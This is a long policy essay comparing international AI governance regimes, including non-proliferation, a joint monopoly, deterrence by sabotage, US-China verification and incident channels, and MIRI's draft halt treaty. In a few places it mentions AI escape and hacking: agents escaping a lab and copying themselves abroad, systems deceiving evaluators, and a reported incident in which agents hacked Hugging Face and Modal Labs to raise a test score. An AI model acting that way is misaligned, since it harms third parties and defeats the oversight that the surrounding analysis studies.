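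NPT+ is easier to start because it confirms the position of the strongest states. Cheating also matters less to them, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did. But members must work constantly to maintain the arrangement, because their companies want to sell to excluded customers and their governments are tempted to overlook violations by friendly states. After the Cold War, Western states replaced the strict export controls they had aimed at the communist bloc with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

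Emery-Xu and colleagues assessed verified limits by reviewing about 40 arms agreements made since 1868. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The treaties that look like exceptions mostly required their members to give up little. States could ban biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there, and it did not restrict their development. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

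This is good evidence that such agreements are difficult, but weaker evidence that they are impossible, because almost every weapon has some substitute and a sceptic can usually find one after a treaty succeeds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which is on their list, limited the number, size and guns of battleships when they were still the core of naval power. A sceptic could fit it to the finding only by counting cruisers and submarines, which states could still build in any number, as substitutes.

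Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too soon to choose a regime, because the choice depends on three things nobody yet knows. One is whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without having the technology or its most dangerous inputs. If they can't, they will resist a club that excludes them. Another is whether AI will help small groups make weapons that can't be defended against, which would make some form of non-proliferation essential.

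It remains unclear whether the temptation to take risks will fade as AI improves. That temptation faded with nuclear weapons once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back, because another warhead then added little and both could accept limits. If AI developers likewise reach a point where a somewhat stronger system is not worth the danger, NPT+ may be enough. If each advance still brings a large advantage, the club's members will keep taking risks, and excluding other countries will only reduce the number of places where a disaster could start. The US government's determination to stay ahead of China suggests that the temptation will not fade soon.

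Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible of the three regimes, but they do not claim that it would be sufficient.

### The monopoly that failed in 1946

The idea of an international monopoly comes from the first year of the nuclear age. A US government committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal studied how to prevent a nuclear arms race. The panel concluded unanimously that inspections alone would not provide security. It reasoned that if countries ran their own nuclear plants, inspectors would have to keep deciding which uses were peaceful, and disputes over those decisions would eventually make the inspection system fail.

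The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants itself. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to work out what it was for, because any such plant would break the rules.

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it refused to surrender its veto. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent,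 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A more generous American offer might have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. But the dispute over who should move first would be just as hard to settle for AI. The United States would not want to hand its best laboratories to an international body before it could check on China, and China would not want to open its data centres while American companies were ahead.

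For AI, advanced chips would take the place of uranium. The monopoly would control their supply, and nobody else could have large clusters of them. Checking would be simpler than under verified limits because nobody would need to determine which model a state was training on its own cluster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss ways to stop one country from taking over the project. Each major power might hold a digital key without which no large training run could start, or the members could build the data centre somewhere that any of them could destroy.

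One argument for a monopoly is that it might work better for AI than it did for nuclear technology. Frontier development is so expensive that it already favours a few very large developers, and a well-funded joint project might get so far ahead that competitors would give up. But states would worry about who controlled the project, especially poorer states with little say in how it was run.

Belfield's joint project would be smaller, led by the United States and open to its democratic allies and their companies. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison than the usual "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would need to guard it from spies. In the F-35 programme, allies share costs and get technology and contracts according to how much they contribute. The programme is also notorious for delays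 and overspending. Belfield ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities, placing it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and the claim that the allied project would be less adversarial than a national one is particularly doubtful, because China would be outside both.

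### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against a monopoly project because rivals would see it as a bid for domination and try to stop it. The paper proposes non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, with governments tracking advanced chips as closely as enriched uranium. To restrain the great powers, it relies on a threat it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, and each would hold back because it expected its rivals to do the same.

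The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the first state to achieve this might become able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of the AI systems. A rival could start with warnings and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres, which are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

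MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it depends on stopping an AI project before it succeeds, rather than on threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do.

The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because each state can use its own spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A government would have to distinguish a recursion from ordinary research in which people use AI tools, and do so early enough to act. It would also need to know when a rival had stopped. Otherwise it might attack a project that was no longer a threat, and the rival would have little reason to comply.

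*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In principle, an AI inspector could examine a rival's work and report only whether the work broke a rule. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which is difficult when either might have tampered with it.

David Abecassis, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, doubts that there would be time for any of this, because he thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that verification would let states agree on earlier warning lines. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state would lose its project whether it obeyed the threat or ignored it, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from sabotage would take money and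 time, and that an escalating series of threats could still steer the state away from the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable argument that threats could slow a determined state, but a weaker argument that they could stop it.

MAIM also conflicts with the security that other strategies require. The case for relying on an American lead assumes that laboratories can keep foreign hackers away from their models, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn states against protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. A laboratory could perhaps guard its models against theft and leave its power supply exposed to attack. However, a hacker who can get in to ruin a training run can often copy the model as well.

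### How far AI resembles uranium

The nuclear analogy works best for chips. Each specialised good on the nuclear export-control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Advanced chips are also physical objects that auditors can count.

The comparison with uranium works much less well for trained models. Uranium takes a long time to enrich, and an inspector can detect a theft by measuring what remains, but copying a model leaves the original intact. Scharre concedes that one leak would be enough to let a model spread. Controls on chips would then do little to limit its use, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

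*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers extending non-proliferation to the algorithms and data behind the models. It cites the US doctrine that information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning the law classifies it automatically, whoever discovers it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the doctrine's constitutionality remains unsettled even for nuclear weapons. The doctrine would be much harder to apply to AI, where many people already know the basic methods.

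Better algorithms also make limits on chips less effective. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model of a given quality halves every six months. At that rate, a state with one-sixteenth of the chips needed for a frontier model could train an equally good one two years later. The frontier would have moved on by then, but the older model's capabilities would be just as dangerous. Non-proliferation would therefore mostly delay the spread of AI, though the delay could give other countries time to prepare.

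Open-weight models shorten the delay. As long as Moonshot and others publish models close to the frontier, a state without its own frontier AI can get most of what it wants without joining an agreement. A workable club would need a rule against releasing dangerous models, and China would have to accept it, because an agreement among allies alone could not stop Chinese developers from releasing them.

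Private ownership is another difference from the nuclear case, in which governments built the weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it may help, since a government can fine a company or take it to court far more easily than it can punish another state. This advantage would disappear if governments took over AI development. Companies can also lobby against controls that lose them customers, as Nvidia has done.

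Robichaud doubts that the benefits would persuade states to join. Nuclear power needs expertise and capital that many countries could not find alone, but companies already sell AI around the world, and in 2023 he saw no market failure for an agency to correct. His objection is weaker now that American officials decide which customers may use some of the strongest models, because a treaty that guarantees access is worth more when access depends on a government's approval. But the provider could still switch off the model in a dispute, so access under a treaty is a poor substitute for a state having its own model.

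Resentment would be hard to avoid. Belfield expects objections from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many AI chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see no way to keep AI in a few countries without creating a two-tier world. They would reduce the division by guaranteeing the excluded countries a share of the economic benefits.

States have accepted a great deal of inequality and intrusion under nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities for IAEA checks, and that some allowed inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs. Many did so because they feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than they resented the privileges of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A country that sees its neighbour's AI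 mainly as commercial competition has no comparable reason to give up its own.

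## The case for mutual checks between the United States and China

The United States and China cannot keep each other out of frontier AI, because both already build it. Each government can regulate its own companies, but an accident in the other country could still harm its people. Supporters of mutual checks therefore want the two governments to agree on limits and monitor each other's compliance, even if no other country joins at first.

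AI developed in one country could harm the other in several ways. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California might copy itself onto servers in Shanghai. If a Chinese developer published a model that was very good at breaking into computers, American hospitals and power companies would have to defend themselves against anyone who downloaded it. An accident could also be mistaken for an attack. If an American laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the US government had ordered the break-in.

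An agreement between the two countries would also weaken a common excuse for moving fast. American AI executives often say they can't slow down because China won't. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, argues that the strongest pressure on these companies comes from one another. If so, a deal with China would remove the excuse but leave the commercial rivalry, and the US government would still have to restrain all its companies at once.

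Mutual checks do not require the United States and China to trust each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact would need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

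### Three ways of checking

Five days after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published the fullest joint study of mutual checks between the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve American, Chinese and European authors, looks at past cooperation for lessons about what the two countries could and could not verify together. It argues that if each country were more confident that the other was keeping its commitments, the two could cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders.

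Shih and colleagues start by turning general goals into claims that someone can check. "AI should be safe" is too vague for an inspector to check. "No company releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until it has passed these five tests" is specific enough, because an inspector can measure the training compute and look at the test results. They then discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

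Oversight depends on people who have the right to examine a laboratory's work, such as a regulator who reads its test results, or to report wrongdoing, such as an employee who reveals that the results were falsified. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its methods and warns that developers' own reports are no substitute for outside scrutiny. But the two countries give these rights to different people. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during development. Dario Amodei has proposed that kind of access for American laboratories, though US law doesn't require it either.

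Proof relies on mathematics and records that are hard to falsify. A developer can run a model's weights through a function that produces a short code called a hash. Anyone with the same weights will get the same code, but nobody can recover the weights from it. A Chinese laboratory could send the hash of a new model to American officials before an outside body tested it. The tester could then confirm that it had examined the registered model and not a safer version. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong suggests similar records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. This works for small calculations, but proving a whole frontier training run this way would still take far more computing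 than the run itself. A hash also can't reveal a model that the laboratory never registered.

Checks on infrastructure could help with unregistered models, because any large model needs chips, a power supply and cables. Devices in a data centre might record how much data moved between groups of chips, which would help distinguish a large training run from ordinary customer use. But each side would have to trust the devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of an American monitoring device, and American officials would not rely on one from Huawei.

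Shih and colleagues therefore want the two countries to research and develop verification methods that both can trust. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. Their paper describes well what negotiators could work on, but it can't show that a working inspection system is available now.

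Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also think verification research is a suitable place to begin. They judge projects by whether they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. Two years later the governments agreed verification rules for two test-limitation treaties that had been pending since the 1970s. In an AI version, one team could try to hide a forbidden training run in a small data centre that contained no secrets, while the other team tried to find it.

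### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says the talks made AI a standing item in the dialogue between the two governments, but the governments took two years to agree to resume them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched. Foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese side, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and the meeting made no meaningful progress.

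In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). Brookings observes that the two sides negotiated when and how to announce this policy, but not how to ensure compliance. Each had its own reasons to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. In the simple model above, this is the case where a side that cheats does worse than it would under mutual restraint, so neither side has much need to check the other. The agreement is therefore a useful precedent for declarations, but a poor one for limits that a government would like to break.

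The next contact came at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, the presidents agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. China's announcement did not give the dialogue's scope. Bessent said the dialogue's purpose was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which would make it a non-proliferation project. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something wider and urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports both remarks.

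A White House fact sheet issued after the September summit says that the two countries established a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The fact sheet also says they agreed to set up a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

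The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which takes its account from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

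American officials went further in conversation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Unlike the first phrase, the second leaves room for autonomous weapons in smaller actions. As VOA points out, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, so no text settles what it covers.

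Nobody has explained how either government would check it. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a weapon fires only after a human presses a button, but that would not show whether the person had really made the decision. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply. The promise still matters politically, because he had previously treated almost any restriction as a gift to China. Officials expected the two presidents to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

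### How incident notices could work

The incident channel requires the least of the two governments, and they could build on it. They would first have to decide when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. This was less of a problem for the Cold War hotline of 1963, because Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The two governments might agree to notify each other whenever an AI system has operated on someone else's computers without its developer's permission. They would also have to decide whether to report failures that stayed inside a laboratory, which the other side would be unlikely to discover.

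Each government also needs a contact the other can reach about AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that most governments have no dedicated AI department, so other countries don't know whom to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*.

A bigger difficulty is that the governments may not know what has happened. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an essay in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that several companies signed at the White House commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The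 Chinese government has more power over its companies but spreads supervision across several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the best Chinese specialists work at private research institutes that have no right to demand access to a company's models. Both governments would therefore need reporting rules at home before they could promise each other prompt and accurate notices.

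Officials must also be willing to use the channels they have. A former US diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that mechanisms that exist on paper can go unused, as during the spy balloon crisis of 2023. After the United States shot the balloon down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group to oversee military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials and industry representatives. After each incident, the two sides would consult and review what had happened. These reviews could become a simple form of verification, because officials could compare the other country's notice of an incident with what their own investigators had found.

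### From shared tests to limits

Shared testing might find a danger earlier than a notice would, because one government notifies the other after the danger has appeared. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

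The two countries share at least some concerns about AI. The latest safety framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, names AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, all of which also worry American laboratories. The framework is only guidance, though, and practice in China is uneven. The Korea Times column cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year.

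The two governments could exchange test methods, but to know whether each other's models had passed, both would also have to run an agreed test, register the model they tested, and let someone repeat the test. Dong favours replicable third-party tests for this reason. Some tests would have to remain secret, because a detailed set of questions about making a biological weapon could help someone build one.

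Access would also be unequal. American testers can download and examine Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models without permission, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models because their owners keep the weights private. Brookings lists open models and China's access to American ones among the issues negotiators still have to settle. China might reasonably ask for supervised access to American models in return for the access American testers already have to Chinese ones.

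A limit on releasing dangerous models would probably be the easiest to add. American officials already influence which models companies may release, and Delo reports that the Chinese government has sent officials to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced ones. A mutual promise not to publish models that fail an agreed test would fit what Bessent described in May as the purpose of the dialogue. It would be fairly easy to monitor, since anyone can see that a company has published a model. But China would give up more than the United States, because open models are an important part of how its companies compete. The promise also would not stop either country from developing a dangerous model and keeping it.

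Limits on development itself would require the declarations and inspections described earlier and an agreed response to violations. The two governments would also need a standing commission to review ambiguous evidence, so that neither resumed the race because of a broken sensor.

### Inspection under the INF Treaty and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other under two treaties that are the closest precedents for such a system. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missile, and New START limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons.

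| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1987 | 2010 |
| Limit on each side | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
| Inspection | Visits to declared sites, and a permanent team outside one missile plant in each country | Up to 18 short-notice visits a year |
| End of inspections | 2001, as the treaty provided | 2020, because of the pandemic |
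| End of the treaty | The United States withdrew in 2019 | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

Both treaties handled the transparency-security tradeoff by limiting what inspectors could see. At Votkinsk, in Russia, American inspectors watched the gate of a plant that made a permitted long-range missile. Part of that missile closely resembled part of a banned one, so the inspectors X-rayed a section of the containers leaving the plant to tell the missiles apart without seeing the whole design. Under New START, an inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid their shape.

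An AI treaty would need equivalents of the X-ray and the covers used in missile inspections, so that inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets. For example, a device might report that a group of chips had stayed below a training limit and reveal nothing else about the model. But a company can switch chips from serving customers to training a model in an afternoon, while a missile stays the same weapon after the inspector leaves. Visits alone would therefore be much less useful for AI than continuous monitoring.

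The way the treaties ended is less encouraging. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. INF inspections had ended 13 years earlier, and the governments had no agreed way to resolve the dispute. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. An AI agreement between two countries could lose support in the same way if a developer in a third country caught up.

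New START broke down mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine, not because the inspection methods had failed. China has also suspended cooperation over a political dispute. According to ChinaTalk, it halted military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. If a crisis over Taiwan stopped AI inspections, each country would be unable to inspect the other's laboratories when it feared them most.

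These precedents also took a long time. Twenty-four years passed between the hotline and the INF Treaty, and in that time the superpowers got used to counting each other's weapons by satellite. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces in a treaty with the United States. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeats the usual argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic because China has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. Chinese leaders could make the same argument about AI as long as China is behind.

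China does have some experience with foreign inspectors. It admits them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and since 2004 it has let US officials visit some Chinese companies to check how they use American goods bought under licence. Chinese officials arrange those visits, and the companies have a reason to cooperate because they want the goods. The operators of a military data centre would have no such incentive to admit inspectors.

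### Whether the rivalry allows more than talk

Many observers think the two governments should aim for something much smaller than inspections. The Korea Times column rejects a package deal and argues only that each side should understand what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", a modest approach in which, as its name suggests, each country would do most of the work at home.

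Recent disputes between the two countries support this caution. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. The American rule on renting chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that same week.

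People on each side also suspect the other's motives for wanting talks. American critics quoted in ChinaFile expect Beijing to use the talks as a cover for complaints about export controls. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xi has opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Both suspicions have some basis, since China wanted the controls lifted and the United States tightened them during the talks.

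Verification is designed for governments that distrust each other, but it can't restrain one that would rather race. At his press conference after Shenzhen, Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept inspections that help preserve that advantage.

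Chinese officials have nonetheless warned about a race. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. But he wanted countries to respond through the United Nations, with all of them helping to write the rules. His speech is better evidence that China would discuss limits than that it would accept American inspectors.

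Summits alone probably won't close this gap. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that Shenzhen was the friendliest of the year's three meetings but would not change America's decision to compete. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese China scholar, as saying that Beijing's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Incident notices and shared tests could still make a misunderstanding less likely, and unlike limits on development, they don't require either side to stop competing.

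### India's complaint of a duopoly

The bilateral approach also annoys countries it leaves out. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian newspaper column, warns that Washington and Beijing could settle what counts as an "incident" or a dangerous capability and then present their definitions to everyone else. The United States, China and India did not sign the declaration on frontier AI that leaders of 20 countries and the European Union launched in September. The columnist thinks India has some influence because the two powers are competing for foreign markets, and wants India to use it before they fix the definitions.

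This complaint is much stronger against limits on development than against a hotline, which mainly helps two governments avoid a misunderstanding. Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere, and American companies operate data centres abroad. American and Chinese inspectors would need permission from those countries to check the machines, and governments that had no part in writing the rules may refuse.

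## The case for a verified halt or slowdown

Mutual checks between the United States and China would begin with notices and shared tests, and limits on development might follow years later. Supporters of a halt think the limits have to come first, because they expect no clear proof that an AI system is dangerous until somebody has built it, when it may be too late to stop.

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who published it in November 2025 and later revised it. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction, because nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read its goals from its weights or correct them by hand.

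Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so a government can reasonably discount them. A halt would also carry risks, including a secret project that succeeds and a war over enforcement. The case for a halt therefore depends on how much it would reduce the total risk, which no survey measures.

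The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The moratorium would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public supports building it.

### Acting before there is proof

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer who intends to stop at the first sign of danger may therefore discover the danger only once the model is finished and someone could already steal or misuse it.

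Stopping early is also easier to verify. Inspectors can concentrate on large training runs before a dangerous model exists, but afterwards they also have to watch what people do with every copy. Delay makes chips harder to find too. Scher and colleagues doubt that any state has a large secret AI facility today, but they expect governments to build some as they realize what superintelligence could do for them.

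Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Governments would therefore need to start work on a verification regime long before it was needed.

The same reasoning could justify banning almost any new technology, and Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a bad way to handle dangerous ones. They make an exception for superintelligence because a failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. Someone who expects early failures to be small and recoverable can reply that waiting produces useful evidence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs,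 to score higher on a test. The damage was limited and OpenAI paused its own training afterwards, but the problem came to light only after the agents had escaped.

If every government fully accepted MIRI's premise, an agreement would need little checking, because a state that cheated would expect to die along with everyone else. The draft agreement contains elaborate checks because some governments will only partly believe the premise, and others will suspect that their rivals don't believe it at all.

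### The ban and its thresholds

Article I of the draft forbids members to develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. Article II defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits training compute instead and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The numbers below come from the revised text as of May 2026.

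| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared facility under monitoring |

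The upper limit is well below the frontier, at about a twentieth of the training compute usually estimated for GPT-4 and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the draft could hardly prevent it, because developers have published the weights of many of them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

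Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty made its members scrap dozens of large warships. But the middle band of the AI draft would apply far beyond the leading developers. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a mid-sized translation model would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.

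### Finding the chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on chip clusters would affect very few individuals but many universities and small companies. The export rule of November 2026, by comparison, starts at about 760 H100s.

Scher and colleagues chose a cutoff of 16 H100 chips to fit the training limits. At half their top speed in a low-precision format, these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one. To stop people from combining several small clusters, the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they have fast connections to each other or work on the same job.

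Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register. They would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would use methods such as cameras and power measurements to check what the chips were doing, and would have chips switched off if they could not determine this.

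Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The draft's limit is well below 100, so a government would have to rely on sales records, its own police and informants, and other governments would have to believe that its search was honest.

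New chips would be easier to track because a few companies dominate their production. Officials would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need consent from both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own chip industry, then leave and keep producing chips for years.

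### Banning research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would weaken non-proliferation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

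The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would let some of this work continue under monitoring and ban anyone from pursuing, funding, publishing or teaching the rest. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

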